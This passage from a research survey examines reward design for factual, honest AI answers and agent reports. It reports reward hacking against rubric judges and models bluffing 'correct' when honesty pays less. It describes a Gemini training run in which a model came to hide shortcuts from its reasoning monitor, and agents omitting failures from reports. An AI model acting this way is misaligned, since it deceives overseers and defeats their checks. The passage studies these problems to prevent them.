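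In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against web search results. Their reward can combine the share of claims with support, the number of supported claims (detail), and a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model (relevance). They trained a separate model with each of several combinations and tested them on six sets of questions:

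| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
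| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most accurate model gave the least useful answers. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. An agent could similarly pad its report with correct facts that don't answer the question.

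According to the paper, rewarding accuracy alone can make answers shorter and less detailed, but its model trained with this reward made more supported claims than the original model. The trained model had first learned from examples with fewer claims, so the reward may have increased the detail.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer trade-off. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of about eleven that were important and supported. One part of the reward compared a new answer with the checklist, and another averaged the scores from a model trained to estimate whether each claim was true.

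Training on the truth score alone raised the share of supported claims on the LongFact questions from 69% to 79%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. On another set, LongWiki, a measure of how many supported facts the answers contained fell from 0.66 to 0.37. After training on the checklist alone, the judge preferred the new answers 95% of the time, though slightly fewer of their claims had support. Combining the two kept the preference rate at 95% and raised the share of supported claims to 70%. Responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during the combined run, and a penalty discouraged answers longer than 850 tokens. The judge's instructions favored comprehensive answers, which partly explains the 95% preference rates.

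A developer could also discourage omissions in agent reports by drawing up a checklist of facts from the log, such as a failed test or an old version on the staging server, and lowering the reward for reports that omit them.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got much shorter answers with a different method. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove the unreliable material from the answers, and trained models to imitate both the labels and the edited answers. Answers became 56% to 63% shorter for the three models whose length they measured. Scores combining accuracy with the number of supported claims still rose. Qwen3-14B went from 67.5 to 73.1, while reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward brought it to 69.2. In a separate test with general questions, a judge mostly preferred the new answers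 for fluency, coherence and accuracy, but the test didn't measure relevance separately.

### Few measurements of extraction errors

None of the three studies reports how often its extractor invents or drops claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* includes no human validation and gives the cost as the reason. Its training reward and final evaluation use different language models, but both follow the VeriScore method. In Metropolitansky and Larson's audit, VeriScore dropped 44% of verifiable elements when it ran on GPT-4o. If the trained model moved its errors into the kinds of statement that VeriScore drops, both the reward and the evaluation would improve without the answers becoming more accurate.

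Li and colleagues trained an extractor on 10,187 examples that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, had produced with Claimify's method. They give no error rate for the extractor, but they tested the other two components. The model that compares answers with the checklist was right on 73 of 81 English questions and 129 of 147 Chinese ones. The truth-scoring model for their main experiments was 83% accurate on 3,000 claims, half of them false.

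The published accuracy and F1 imply that this truth-scoring model passed about 21% of false claims and failed about 12% of true ones, for a Youden index of 0.67. False claims were much rarer in the data Li and colleagues used to build the reward, at about 5% of the claims with a clear verdict. At that rate, about three quarters of the claims the model marked as false would be true. This is only a rough guide, because the reward uses the model's scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

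Dropped claims probably also affected Li and colleagues' results. One version of their reward used the truth-scoring model only for claims that weren't on the checklist. It did slightly worse on most measures, which they attribute to gaps in the checklist, caused partly by incomplete extraction. Their evaluation may share some of these errors, because Qwen2.5-72B produced the extractor's training examples, judged the claims for the checklist, and extracted and judged claims in the final tests.

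Luo and colleagues didn't measure extraction or checking errors either. GPT-5 classified 96% of 1,000 edited answers as adding nothing new, but this tests only the editing and not the labels it was based on. One of their experiments suggests what wrong labels would do. They flipped some of the labels in a trained model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. Marking reliable steps as unreliable made the answers shorter, and marking unreliable steps as reliable made them longer. A checker that often rejects correct claims could therefore train a model to leave them out.

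### Wrong credit from a weak judge

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Rubric-based training rewards a model for each criterion that a judge marks as met, so wrongly crediting a criterion has the same effect as a false pass. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing the training judge with a panel of three other judges. They counted a criterion as exploited if the training judge accepted it and the panel rejected it.

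A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as much wrong credit as a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions throughout training. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, or when it contained a related idea instead of the one required. The stronger judge therefore made far fewer errors, but the same kinds of answers could still exploit them. The panel used to identify wrong credit also consisted of language models, so any mistakes it shared with the training judge wouldn't be counted.

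The same weakness would affect a claim such as "All the requested changes are complete", which is false if even one change is missing. Splitting it into one claim per change should make a partial success harder to mistake for a complete one.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed errors that arose naturally. A 2026 follow-up, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduces a test environment in which the judge has known biases, so researchers can trace a learned behavior to its cause.

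None of these experiments trained an agent on reports whose claims had been checked against the agent's log. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* leaves agents to future work, and Gupta and Joshi found no such study in their survey.

### Rewards that discourage disclosure

An agent that admits a problem may earn less reward than one that hides it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when this happens. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program then checks. If it answers "correct", it earns a fixed reward without any check.

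A model that answers "correct" on a buggy function is always rewarded, even if it knows the answer is false. Suppose that reward is 1, and the model can find a working example of the bug 70% of the time. If a working example also earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0, trying to show the bug earns 0.7 on average, which is less than the false answer earns. The reward for a working example must be at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for the honest answer to break even.

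This calculation predicted the results well. In tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, the model never ended up mostly bluffing when honesty was rewarded more than bluffing. When the reward for honesty was well below the break-even point, most runs did end that way, though some runs just below it recovered because the model became better at proving its honest answers. Rewarding honesty too much also caused errors. At three times the break-even reward, two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

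An unchecked answer is like a claim in an agent report that the log neither confirms nor refutes. If the checker passes all such claims, an agent can safely write "no problems remain", while an agent that admits a problem may have to explain it correctly.

Google has described training that made a model less open about what it was doing. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model.

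According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

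Final reports differ from written reasoning, but rewarding them could create similar pressure. If an agent loses reward for writing "I skipped the payments tests" but not for leaving it out, training will favor the omission, which claim-by-claim checking can't detect.
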